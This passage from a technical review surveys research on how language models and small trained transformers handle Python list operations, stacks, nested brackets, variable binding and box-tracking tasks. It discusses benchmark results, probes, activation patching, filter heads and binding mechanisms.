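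The models tested included the open models Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, Gemma 4, Llama 3.2 and Ministral 3, as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. On 20-item lists, accuracy at naming the item a given number of places from the start rose from 22.9% for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to 83.9% for the 9-billion-parameter version. When counting from the end, accuracy rose only from 5.8% to 16.1%, compared with 5% for guessing. The larger model always counted the items in a list correctly, so its errors were not due to losing track of the length.

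Zhang and colleagues also report that Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning switched off, misidentified the second-to-last letter of "X, V, Z, Y" 27% of the time. Their second example, which they describe as a failure to find the second-to-last line of a two-line code snippet, is less convincing. The snippet is an if/elif statement with two branches of two lines each, and they asked the model for a "branch", which could mean more than one thing.

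These results don't show that models fail at a single pop(), because the averages cover every position from the end, not just the last. A single pop() returns the item just before the closing bracket, which a model could find without counting. The finding matters more for repeated pops. The third call to pop() on a printed list returns the item that was originally third from the end, so the model has to count backward unless it has written out the shortened list or keeps an internal equivalent. Repeated calls to pop(0) require counting forward instead.

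If counting backward were the main difficulty in DSR-Bench, models should do worse on stacks than on queues, but the results are mixed. On short sequences, Llama-3.3 scored 0.09 for stacks and 0.58 for queues, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.97 for stacks and 0.82 for queues. The tasks also mix additions with removals and require the model to give the remaining items, so they don't test counting backward cleanly.

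Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model records each item's position as it reads the list, which would help with counting forward. The model can't compute an item's distance from the end at that point, because the rest of the list hasn't appeared yet, so it has to subtract one position from another later. They did not test this explanation inside a model.

Letting models reason before answering helped only the larger ones. With up to 256 tokens of reasoning, average accuracy rose from 63% to 94% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B but stayed about the same or fell slightly for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models.

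To see whether training could fix the problem, the researchers built PosBench, a set of about 70,000 examples that emphasises counting backward and counting from another item. They fine-tuned models on it with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. They then tested the models on PyIndex, a separate set of short Python expressions whose values the model has to predict. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5:

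| Expression | Example | Before | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward index | xs[k] | 93% | 99% |
| Backward index | xs[-k] | 17% | 71% |
| Computed index | xs[a+b] | 22% | 68% |
| Chained operations | sorted(xs)[k] | 23% | 72% |
| Nested index | xs[xs[k]] | 6% | 44% |

Backward indexing is the closest of these tests to a lookup in real code, since xs[-1] is the value that pop() returns. The study reports 20 examples per row, but 20 single answers can't produce a figure such as 17%, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The gain on backward indexing after brief training is still very large, which suggests that much of the original weakness was due to lack of practice, since the architecture was unchanged. Updating all the weights, with different training settings, raised the overall score only from 32.2% to 36.2%, compared with 70.8% for LoRA.

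Neither DSR-Bench nor *The Position Curse* covers the models released in autumn 2026, so it is unclear whether the newest models still have this weakness when they answer without reasoning.

### Small models trained on a stack

Pretrained models may do badly on stacks because they have seen few such problems. In *Tasklets* (November 2026), Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues reduced that uncertainty by training small models from scratch on each task. They compared 24 architectures, including a standard two-layer transformer, each with roughly 150,000 to 200,000 parameters. Every task had 100,000 training examples and 3,000 test examples.

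In the single-stack task, the input is a sequence of 100 tokens, and the stack starts empty. One symbol means "push the next number" and another means "pop", and the model has to predict the value that each pop returns. If the instructions are push 3, push 8, pop, push 6, pop, pop, the answers are 8, 6 and 3. A second task uses four independent stacks, and each instruction names the stack it applies to.

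Most architectures did well on the single stack, while accuracy on four stacks varied more. The scoring may explain part of that difference. Zuhri and colleagues averaged accuracy over individual answers for single-stack operations, but for most tasks they counted a sequence as correct only if every answer in it was right. They don't make clear which rule they applied to the four-stack task.

The scoring also makes it harder to compare the stack results with those from their state-tracking tasks. In one of these tasks, the model reads a series of digits and gives the last digit of the running total after each one. Transformers and several other architecture families scored near zero. Unlike a popped value, a running total need not appear anywhere in the input, so attention can't just copy it. But each sequence requires more than 120 answers, and a model that got 95% of them right independently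 would complete only about 0.1% of sequences without an error. The gap in ability between this task and the stack tasks is therefore probably smaller than the gap in scores.

### Does training on code help?

Earlier tests used objects in boxes. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, compared models with versions of the same models given further training on code. Each prompt described one to twelve changes, and the model had to state what every box contained at the end.

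They reported accuracy by the number of changes to the box in question. The original Llama 7B answered correctly for 97.9% of the boxes that never changed, where copying the opening description is enough, but for only 4.3% of those that changed at least once. Its overall accuracy of 28.7% is therefore a poor measure of how well it handles either kind of box.

Further training on code consistently improved accuracy on boxes whose contents had changed for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The gains were small for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B. The best score on changed boxes was 64.9%, from a 70-billion-parameter CodeLlama that was also trained to follow instructions. Further training on mathematics did not consistently help, though some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code datasets.

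Newer results make it less clear what the code training improved. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) replaced the boxes with short, natural-sounding stories in which people move objects around. A model with 410 million parameters and no specialisation in code reached human-level accuracy. The human average on multiple-choice questions was 79.3%. Drożdż and Heilbron argue that the boxes task resembles executing a program, so its difficulty may come partly from its format.

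Apart from its format, their own task is also easier because each question is about where one object ended up, and the small models only had to give the correct location a higher probability than an incorrect one. Listing everything in a box, like printing a list after several changes, requires the model to find all the right items and leave out the others. Code training may help with producing that complete list, with the program-like wording, or with both.

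Accuracy can also depend on the required answer. In additional tests by Tang and colleagues, many of CodeLlama-13B's errors came from failing to output "nothing" when a box was empty. Excluding empty boxes doubled its accuracy in one comparison. Llama-3.1-70B was much more reliable, but with one type of prompt its accuracy fell from 91.5% on the boxes with the fewest changes to 55.3% on those with the most.

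### Different mechanisms with the same score

Even a perfect score doesn't show how a model found the answers. For the sequence push 3, push 8, pop, push 6, pop, pop, one method is to keep a copy of the stack and update it after each operation. After the first pop the copy holds only 3, and after the next push it holds 3 and 6.

Another method tracks how many items the stack holds at each point, by subtracting pops from pushes, without storing the stack itself. At each pop, it finds the most recent push that brought the count to its current value. Before the first pop the count is 2, and the latest push to reach 2 added the 8. Before the second pop the count is 2 again, and the latest push to reach it added the 6. Before the last pop the count is 1, and the latest push to reach it added the 3.

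Both methods give 8, 6 and 3, and both work on every valid sequence, so correct answers cannot distinguish them. Errors can hint at the method. When Zhang and colleagues asked the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to count from the end of a list, its answers clustered on a few positions regardless of the question, which suggests a crude shortcut rather than a slightly inaccurate count. But if a model makes no errors, only its internal vectors can show which method it uses.

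## Small transformers trained on list and stack tasks

The method a pretrained model uses is hard to identify, partly because its training text is vast and varied. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on a single artificial task. They then know all the training data and can compare the true state of the list or stack at every token with the network's internal vectors.

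### Circuits for editing strings

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten string edits. Four of them take two strings, separated by a comma:

| Operation | Input | Output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| append | F1 B1 , U1 A1 G1 | F1 B1 U1 A1 G1 | 84.8% |
| prepend | F1 B1 , U1 A1 G1 | U1 A1 G1 F1 B1 | 83.2% |
| remove_first | Z1 P1 N1 , A1 D1 | A1 D1 | 97.5% |
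| remove_second | F1 B1 , U1 A1 G1 | F1 B1 | 99.9% |

These operations work on whole strings, despite their names. remove_first drops the entire first string, while Python's pop(0) drops one item, and append joins two strings the way Python joins two lists. The other six operate on a single string. Copy reprints it, echo writes the last symbol twice, repeat writes the whole string twice, reverse reverses the order of its symbols, swap exchanges the first and last symbols, and shift moves the first symbol to the end. Shift is the closest to ordinary list operations because it is equivalent to calling pop(0) and then appending the returned item.

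To isolate a circuit, the researchers looked for a small set of activations (the individual numbers that the attention and feed-forward layers output) that could reproduce the model's behaviour on one operation. They held every other activation at its average value over examples of that operation. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so they trained a mask $m$, with one entry between 0 and 1 for each activation, to minimise

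$$\text{mismatch with the full model's output} + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

and gradually forced each entry to 0 or 1. They also tried the method on transformers compiled directly from short programs, where the true circuit is known, and it recovered every neuron.

The size of a circuit depends on λ, which sets the penalty for keeping activations. For copy, raising λ from one millionth to one thousandth cut the share of activations kept from 30% to 10% and lowered the match with the full model from 0.999 to 0.833 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used a smaller penalty for the two-string operations than for the one-string ones, so the large prepend circuit, with 39% of activations, cannot be compared directly with the small copy circuit. Comparing the two removals is fairer because both used the same λ, and the remove_first circuit was notably larger than the remove_second circuit.

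The remove_first circuit also did well on remove_second, but the remove_second circuit could not do remove_first. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that remove_second needs little more than copying up to the comma and stopping, whereas remove_first has to find where the second string starts.

Substituting one operation's circuit for another's can look more successful than it is when the score includes tokens that don't test the operation. Running the copy circuit on swap problems gave a match of 0.64 over the whole output, but most of the matching tokens were in the middle of the string, which swap doesn't change. On the tokens where copy and swap require different answers, the match was 0.01.

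Most pairs of circuits shared 20–30% of the activations that either one used. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift shared 36–42% with each other. Two random sets that each contained a fifth of the activations would share about 11% by this measure. The reverse, swap and shift circuits did worse on each other's tasks than some pairs with less overlap, so sharing more activations didn't reliably make circuits interchangeable.

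Merging two circuits sometimes produced a circuit that could perform an operation neither could do alone. The repeat and reverse circuits together performed echo, which doubles a string's last symbol, with 78% accuracy, and swap and reverse together performed shift with 33%. Reversing a string and repeating it does not produce echo, so this is not composition in the programmer's sense. The full model had already learned echo, and the merger may have restored enough of the parts that echo uses. Merging can also destroy an ability. The echo circuit scored 93% on echo by itself but 6% when merged with the reverse circuit. All the published mergers involve one-string edits, so it is unknown whether merging an append circuit with a removal circuit would produce anything useful.

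The network also differs from code models such as CodeLlama in having an encoder that processes the whole input, including the name of the operation, before a decoder starts generating output. Models like CodeLlama have to process a list that comes before the call without information about the operation.

### Reading and removing stack depth

A model might keep track of a stack's depth, the number of items on it. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, looked for depth in one-layer transformers trained on strings of brackets. The simplest strings use one kind of bracket, so all the items on the stack are identical and the depth is the complete state. "Shuffle" strings interleave several kinds of bracket, and each kind only has to balance on its own, so ([)] is allowed. The model then needs a count for each kind but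 not the order of the items. This is closer to tracking the lengths of several lists than to working out what pop() returns.

At each position, the model had to predict every token that could legally come next. After `([`, both closing brackets are legal, but after `([)`, only the square one is. The legal tokens therefore depend on whether the number of unclosed brackets of each type is zero.

Probes recovered the depths from the final vectors with high accuracy, while control probes trained on randomised depths stayed near chance. Tiwari and colleagues state that this doesn't show whether the model uses the depths.

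A depth probe can succeed even on an untrained network. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied saved copies of Pythia-1B, a pretrained general-purpose model, from every stage of its training. Before any training, a linear probe on an early layer already explained 86% of the variation in bracket depth. This is probably because untrained attention spreads almost evenly over the preceding tokens, and an even average reflects the balance of opening and closing brackets. A probe for the distance back to the latest unmatched opening bracket explained only 3% of the variation before training and 68% at the end. Running the depth probe on an untrained copy of the model would reveal this problem, which randomised labels can't do.

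*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) tested whether the depth signal matters in the same kind of one-layer model. Singh trained a linear probe for depth and subtracted the main direction in the probe's weights from the model's vectors, increasing the share subtracted in steps from none to all. With six kinds of bracket, accuracy on whole sequences fell to nearly 0% as the share rose. Removing random directions had no effect.

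Part of this collapse comes from the scoring, which counts a whole sequence as wrong if even one of its up to 50 predictions is wrong. Accuracy per position fell far less.

Singh also removed the depth direction at the very end of the network, so the altered vectors went straight to the output layer without passing through the transformer's layers again. At that point, whether depth is zero or nonzero is nearly the answer itself, because it determines which closing brackets are legal. The experiment is good evidence that the output layer reads the depth direction, but it can't show whether the network uses depth earlier to compute something else.

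### Finding the top of the stack

A task with several kinds of properly nested brackets is closer to pop() and requires more than a count. The next closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched, which is the top of the stack and the item that pop() would return.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on strings of brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to 10 deep. Each network had two layers with one attention head per layer. The networks were 98.2–100% accurate on closing brackets that came at least 10 tokens after their matching opening brackets.

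A probe on the internal vectors identified the top of the stack perfectly but predicted depth much less accurately. The correlation between predicted and true depth was about 0.40–0.45 when measured separately at each stage of the string, and 0.67 over all positions together. For the distance between two brackets in the tree formed by the nesting, the correlation was 0.35.

The researchers then removed the depth and distance directions from the residual stream, as Singh did with depth. To disrupt the top-of-stack signal, they blocked attention from the closing position to the matching opening bracket.

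| Intervention | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Remove the depth direction | 0 |
| Remove two distance directions | 0 |
| Remove two random directions | −19.7 |
| Block attention to the matching bracket | −96.7 |
| Block attention to a random token | −1.4 |

The distance results come from the basic model, and the depth and attention results come from four variants with more kinds of bracket or deeper nesting. Depth was easier to read in some of these variants, where a probe explained 71–89% of its variation, but removing the depth signal had no effect even there.

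The attention head in the second layer placed at least 98% of its attention on the matching bracket, compared with about 1.3% under uniform attention. Blocking only that link nearly always produced the wrong answer.

Activation patching also located the lookup in the second layer's attention. Sharma and colleagues changed an opening bracket to a different kind, so that the model predicted the wrong partner, and then restored the original vector at the closing position. This fixed every prediction when done after the second layer's attention, but had no effect when done before it. The later patch was bound to work, because no subsequent step brings in information from other positions. The useful evidence is the earlier patch's failure, which shows that information about the kind of bracket had not yet reached the closing position.

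The signals are less comparable than they appear in the table, because blocking attention and removing a direction are different operations. Accuracy fell much less when the researchers removed the top-of-stack direction from the residual stream than when they blocked the attention link. A small effect in the residual stream therefore does not prove that the information is unused.

### Why the depth results differ

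In Singh's task, depth determines the answer directly, because a closing bracket is legal whenever the depth is above zero. In the nested strings, depth doesn't determine which of 20 closing brackets the model should write, though it could help the model find the matching opening bracket.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes a hand-written, two-layer version of the counting method described earlier for pushes and pops. In the first layer, an attention head averages over all the tokens so far, counting opening brackets as positive and closing ones as negative. This gives the depth divided by the number of tokens, which the feed-forward layer converts into a separate vector for each depth. In the second layer, attention finds the latest opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth.

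Once the head has fetched that bracket, the network no longer needs the depth. Sharma and colleagues fitted their depth and distance probes to the output of the last layer, where removing depth would come too late to disrupt the search. In a follow-up that supports this explanation, they removed the directions found by the probes from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where attention goes. The share of attention on the matching bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. But they report no comparison with random directions for this test, and removing random directions from the residual stream had done a lot of damage.

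Networks can also learn different solutions to the same task. One of the additional models trained by Sharma and colleagues did the lookup in its first layer instead of its second, with similar accuracy. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), transformers trained on nested brackets varied much more. All were more than 97% accurate, but their attention patterns differed widely, even between three-layer models with the same architecture and training data. In two-layer models with a simplified first layer, most of the patterns did not resemble a stack. Another network trained on the same task as Sharma and colleagues' model may therefore not use the sharp lookup they found.

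### Following variables through a program

Brackets have no names, but a program usually stores a list in a variable, and other variables may refer to it. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on short programs that contain only assignments. A shortened example is:

```
a = 1
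b = a
d = 2
e = d
c = b
f = e
#f:
```

The last line is a query for the value of f. The model has to follow f to e, e to d, and d to 2, and ignore the chain that leads to 1. The actual programs had 16 assignments, and the answer was up to four steps away. They don't insert or remove anything, so the task tests only the lookup part of a list operation and the binding between a name and its value.

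The model learned in three stages. During the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, mostly because the model named the digit on the first or second line. This shortcut worked fairly often because the program generator favoured long chains, which tend to start early. Later, accuracy rose above 99.9% as the model learned to follow the chains. Training runs with five other random seeds went through the same three stages.

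The shortcut remained in the final model, which still sent the digit almost directly to the end of the prompt when the answer was on the first line. Accuracy on these first-line answers fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17. When the answer came later, accuracy stayed high from 2 to 25 lines. A model can therefore fail on longer inputs because of an old shortcut, even if it has also learned a method that would work.

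The model also handled chains of up to 13 steps when the answer was not on the first two lines. These problems may be easier than their length suggests, because a 13-step chain in a program with 16 assignments leaves at most three other lines, so the model has at most four digits to choose from.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the model keeps a running record of every variable. They trained linear probes to recover the complete program state from the vectors at the end of each line. At the best layer, the probe recovered the correct value for only 30.87% of the assigned variables and the complete state in 8.90% of cases. That 8.90% is partly due to easy cases, because only one variable has a value after the first line. A probe that got the state right only after the first line would score 6.25% if each of the 16 lines counts equally.

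The probes could fail in this way if the record is spread over many tokens, since each probe read only one vector. Patching supports that explanation. The researchers changed the digit at the start of a chain, such as the 2 in the example above, then copied single vectors from the altered run into the original one and checked whether the model gave the new digit. Patches produced the new digit at the 2, then in later layers at the d in `e = d`, at the e in `f = e`, and finally at the query. Attention heads in layers 6 to 9 carried the digit along the chain, and heads in layer 11 moved it to the end of the prompt. The tracing was incomplete for the longest chains.

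Wu and colleagues conclude that the model tracks only the relevant variables, by routing values through attention when they are needed. This can be only partly true, because the vectors at `e = d` can't depend on a question about f that comes later. The model therefore has to move the 2 to that line whether or not the question is about f. Only the last steps, from the end of the chain to the answer, can depend on the question. The model is better described as storing a value at each line and looking one up at the end than as calculating the answer entirely on demand.

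### Comparison with pretrained models

In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found evidence of a more explicit stack. Their task used four kinds of properly nested brackets. They modelled the part of the residual stream that depends on the stack as

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} (o_i + e_{i,s_i})$$

where $d$ is the depth, $o_i$ marks place $i$ on the stack as filled, and $e_{i,s_i}$ records which kind of bracket is there. This resembles the formula that McCoy and colleagues tested on lists, since it also ties each item to a position.

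Ji and colleagues then removed these directions from the outputs of eight components in the model's early layers. Accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random sets of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. In more natural contexts, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 58.2%, though that test had only 177 closing brackets. So a pretrained model uses information about a stack's contents, but the fitted stack code explains only 8–13% of the variation in the residual stream at the layers they checked.

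The clear attention pattern in the small models carries over less well to larger ones. In Pythia, one late head that helps find the matching bracket gave that bracket only 18% of its attention on average. Several heads contribute to the lookup, and the circuit has 26 components. Someone looking for a single decisive attention link in a large model, like the one Sharma and colleagues blocked, could easily miss the mechanism.

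Small transformers can also learn list lookups that much larger models fail at. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained four-layer transformers to return the item at a given position in a list, and the models learned the task at every length from 8 to 256. None of the five pretrained models they tested without reasoning could do it reliably at length 128. The transformer architecture can therefore do this lookup in a single prediction, so the pretrained models' failures must have other causes, such as their training or the way they split text into tokens.

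Pretrained models did well at checking whether a given connection appears in a list of connections, but the small transformers failed to learn this task from feedback on the final answer alone. They learned it when the researchers gave them feedback on every connection. The small transformers also struggled to chain lookups by matching earlier tokens. They managed two lookups in a row only on the shortest inputs and never managed three, whereas the model trained by Wu and colleagues could follow four assignments. That model had three times as many layers and about seven times as many training examples, and the tasks were different, so a small model's failure is weak evidence of what a larger one could learn.

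Even on tasks they had learned, the small models had trouble with inputs longer than those they had trained on. They could handle brackets nested up to four deep at every length from 8 to 256 if they trained on strings of that length. But when Altabaa and colleagues trained them only on lengths up to 32, none of the 27 combinations of model size and position encoding stayed accurate up to length 256.

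## Interventions in pretrained models: finding and inserting an item

To delete the 8 from [3, 8, 6] or return the last item, a model first has to find that item. The most detailed patching work on lists in pretrained models is about searching by meaning, such as finding the fruit in a list of objects.

### Filter heads

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B short lists in English, each followed by a question. When asked for the fruit in the list "bus, peach, scooter, phone, pen", the model should answer "Peach". Programmers call this kind of selection a filter because it tests every item and keeps those that pass. The task resembles the search that remove(8) requires, but the model removes nothing from the list and the prompt contains no Python.

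At the last token of the prompt, some attention heads in the middle layers attend mainly to the item that fits the question. Attention depends on how well a query matches the keys, so when the question asks for a fruit, the query at this token might encode the test "is a fruit". To check this, the researchers saved a head's query from a prompt that asked for a fruit and inserted it into a run on a different list, where the question asked for a vehicle. The head's attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit in the new list.

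Patching one head often left the model's answer unchanged, probably because other heads still carried the original question. The researchers therefore trained a mask to find heads whose queries, when replaced together, would switch the answer. The mask selected 79 "filter heads", less than 2% of the model's heads. Replacing all 79 queries made the fruit the highest-scoring item on the new list in 86.3% of 512 tests.

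The query carries a general test for fruit rather than the answer to the first prompt. An encoded answer such as "plum" could also have made the patch work, because its vector would resemble "apple" more than "watch". But the patched query still succeeded 80% of the time when the first prompt asked for a fruit and its list contained none. When the researchers patched the query and then exchanged the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, the model chose the unrelated item in 78.3% of cases, so the keys carry what each item is. Adding a "fruit" query to a "vehicle" query produced a search for either kind, which worked 65% of the time.

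The mask had used only questions about kinds of object. The same heads worked for some other conditions but not all:

| Condition | Success of the patched query |
|---|---|
| Kind of object | 86.3% |
| Person's profession | 83.6% |
| Country of a landmark | 57.6% |
| Person's nationality | 50.4% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4.1% |

Telling the model in advance to recall each person's nationality raised that score to 62.5%, which suggests that the heads work best when the relevant fact is already in the item's vector. The list's language and layout made little difference. In Gemma-2-27B, a query from an English prompt succeeded on 82% of English lists, 85% of Thai lists and 81% of bulleted lists.

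To measure how much Llama depends on these heads, Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked them at the last token from reading anything except the marker at the start of the text. They used only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Accuracy in picking the one matching item fell to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when they blocked 79 random heads. They then blocked heads located in the same way for other tasks. Accuracy fell to 13.1% for naming the first match and 9.2% for naming the last, but only to 89.8% for counting matches and 98.6% for answering whether there was a match. The model must therefore do those last two tasks mostly without these heads. Python's membership test, `8 in xs`, also checks whether there is a match, so it may not depend on filter heads either.

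It is also unclear whether filter heads find the 8 that remove(8) should delete, because no experiment has tried a condition such as "equals 8". Finding it is more a matter of matching tokens than of judging meaning, and filter heads don't handle every kind of test, since they failed on rhymes. Ordinary induction heads are not an obvious alternative, because patching the queries of token-matching heads never switched the answer in the fruit task.

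### Marking items in advance

In these experiments, the question came after the list. When the question comes first, the model can check each item as it reads the list and store the result in that item's vectors. Sen Sharma and colleagues compare this with eager evaluation in programming, where a program computes a value before it is needed.

They tested the idea by replacing every item's vectors with those the same word gets in neutral text, which removes any such record. Accuracy fell to 46.1% when the question came first. It stayed at 96.1% when the question came last, as expected, because the model has nothing to record about the items before it reads the question.

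In a more decisive experiment, they planted a false record that an item was the right answer. They ran the same list under several different questions and assembled a new run from the items' vectors. Only one item's vectors came from a run in which it had been the right answer, and that item was wrong for the question in the new run. They also replaced the vectors at the end of the prompt with those from a run with yet another question. When they made this second patch in early layers, the model followed neither question and chose the item with the planted record. The planted record had almost no effect in prompts with the question last.

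The model doesn't switch completely from one method to the other. Queries taken from question-first prompts still redirected the search in 39.8% of question-last prompts, so the filter heads carry some of the condition even when the records in the items mostly determine the answer.

A Python program can define a list before or after the code that deletes an item from it. If a prompt gives `xs = [3, 8, 6]` before `xs.remove(8)`, the model can't mark the 8 for deletion as it reads the list. It could do so if a function that removes 8 appears first and the program then passes it the list. The model might therefore use different mechanisms for the same deletion in these two prompts, and a circuit found with one might not explain errors on the other.

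### Looking up a position in a Python list

Unlike filtering by meaning, pop() and pop(0) depend on an item's position. A small exploratory study from 2026 examined indexing, a related operation. Its prompts to the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 imitated a Python console, with a list of six random digits followed by an expression such as `nums[4]`. The model answered 194 out of 200 correctly. All the indices counted from the start of the list, so the study didn't test counting from the end, where behavioural tests have found weakness.

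At each layer, linear probes trained on the last token from 600 prompts predicted digits in the list. One probe predicted the requested digit, and six others each predicted the digit at a fixed index, regardless of which digit the prompt requested. Accuracy for the requested digit jumped from about 30% to 85% at layer 13 and later came close to 100%. Among the fixed-index probes, accuracy was always at least 70% for the first digit but stayed between 35% and 60% for most of the others. One reading is that the model brings much of the list to the last token and then selects the requested digit.

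That reading needs a higher baseline than the 10% chance of guessing a digit. With six positions and ten possible digits, a vector that held only the requested digit would still match the digit at any fixed index 25% of the time (1/6 + 5/6 × 1/10). Scores of 35–60% are above that, but they are weaker evidence for a copy of the whole list than the 10% baseline suggests. The study also didn't change any vectors, so it can't show whether the model uses what the probes recovered. Its results do suggest a place to start patching, just before layer 13.

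### The box task

Tang and colleagues went beyond lookup to study what happens inside a model when a container's contents change. Their seven-box prompts contain up to 12 changes, and each of the 100 possible objects is a single token. They ran most of the experiments on CodeLlama-13B and repeated some on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B. The opening descriptions have the form "The apple is in Box 0" instead of "Box 0 contains the apple", which the original version of the task used. If the description and the final sentence had the same form, the model could find the answer by matching the preceding words, as an induction head does.

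The scoring is less strict than it would be for a Python list, because the objects in a box have no order. For a box with a peach and a watch, the first token is correct if it names either object, and the full answer is correct in either order. In a Python list the order matters, so after append(5) on [3, 8, 6], only 3 can come first.

### Is there a running record?

A program that executes these instructions would keep a record of all seven boxes and update it after each change. Tang and colleagues looked for such a record at the last token before the model names an object, "the". For each of the 100 objects, a probe predicted which box it was in or that it was in none. On objects that the prompt mentioned, accuracy stayed below 0.3 in every layer, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. Probes that predicted only whether the object was in the box in question reached nearly 0.9.

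The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because only about one mentioned object in seven is in the queried box, so a probe that always answered "no" would score around 0.86. It is more informative that the probes found 63% of the objects in the box, and that 57% of the objects they placed there were correct. That is still far above guessing, since nearly all of the 100 objects are absent. The comparison between the two kinds of probe is also uneven, because choosing among eight possibilities is harder than answering yes or no. Even so, the last token clearly holds much better information about the queried box than about the others.

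The model seems to assemble the contents of the queried box only at the last token, rather than keeping a record for each box at the point where the prompt changes it. In "Put the watch into Box 1", the token "1" comes after the object and the instruction, so its vector could hold the updated contents of Box 1. But probes on that vector recovered only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were correct. Probes on the box number in the final sentence did similarly poorly, at 36% and 9%.

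The researchers also found no sign of the remaining possibility, that the model works through the changes one at a time at the last token, using successive layers. Suppose Box 1 starts with a peach, receives a watch, and then loses the peach. If the model worked step by step, an early layer should represent the peach alone, a later one both objects, and a still later one the watch. The researchers trained probes for each of the earlier states, but these states were no easier to read in earlier layers. Accuracy changed across the layers in much the same way for all the states, and the probes for earlier states were generally less accurate than the one for the final state. Llama-3.1-70B gave the same result.

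Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel once the question specifies a box. This fits their results, but the probes read one token at a time and would miss a record spread over many tokens, like the stored values that patching revealed in the small transformer trained by Wu, Geiger and Millière. The finding rules out a complete, easily readable record in one place, but the model may still do some of the work before the end.

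The result may also depend on the wording of the task. Every instruction about a box names its object, so the model can collect the names without working out the intermediate contents. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is why their result differs from an earlier one, in which small models fine-tuned on reorderings combined the steps layer by layer. Two calls to pop(), however, look identical in the text but remove different items, and what the second removes depends on what the first left behind. A model that handles boxes by gathering names in parallel would need another method for these calls.

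### How a model ties an item to its container

To gather the contents of Box 1, the model needs some internal link between each object and its box. Researchers call this link a binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with pairs of facts, for example that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds the same kind of label to both members of a pair:

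$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $e$ is the person, $a$ is the country and $k$ is the number of the pair. The $f$ vectors represent the words, and the $b$ vectors represent the pair each word belongs to. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose $b$ vector represents the same pair as Bob's.

If labels are added in this way, subtracting one and adding another should change the model's answer about who lives where. The researchers estimated the difference between the labels of the two pairs by averaging over many prompts, then used it to swap the labels of the two countries in the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. Accuracy on the original pairing fell from 99–100% to 0–3%. When they swapped the labels of both the countries and the people, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to 97–99%. Random vectors had almost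 no effect. In a Python prompt with lists called `xs` and `ys`, the equivalent change would make the model treat an item of `xs` as an item of `ys`. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues did something similar when they moved a letter between lists in GPT-OSS-20b.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, then traced how LLaMA-7B gets from question to answer, using boxes whose contents never change. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads that matched the full model's 66% accuracy when they replaced the output of each remaining head with its average. Random sets of 72 heads scored zero.

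The heads in the middle of this route pass on the object's position. In one test, the donor prompt asked about its third box, which held a computer, and the receiving prompt asked about its first box. After the patch, the model named the third object in the receiving prompt, a cross, instead of "computer". The same circuit also reproduced 88–89% of the accuracy of two versions of the model with further training on arithmetic, so the extra training seems to have improved the existing mechanism more than it added a new one.

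*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a general form of this mechanism, called a lookback. The model copies a piece of identifying information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside content the model may use later. The other, the pointer, sits at the token where the model uses that content. Attention matches the pointer to the address and copies the content to the pointer's token.

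Their evidence comes from Llama-3-70B and short stories in which two characters fill containers with drinks. In one pair of stories, the right answer was "coffee" in the receiving run and "tea" in the donor run. Patching the last token's vector after layer 56 produced "tea", so by then the vector held the answer itself. Patching it between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", which was not the right answer in either run. The patch had carried over the donor's pointer to the first drink in the story, and the first drink in the receiving story was beer. This is strong evidence that the model locates an item first and fetches it a few layers later. Chen, Zhang and Feng saw the same order when they transplanted a selection from one table of people to another.

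All of this works best with few items. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, extended the prompts to 20 groups of items and found that position alone explains the model's choice only near the beginning and end. In the middle it accounted for about 20% of the choices, and many of the others fell on neighbouring groups. They modelled the logit of the candidate in group $i$ as

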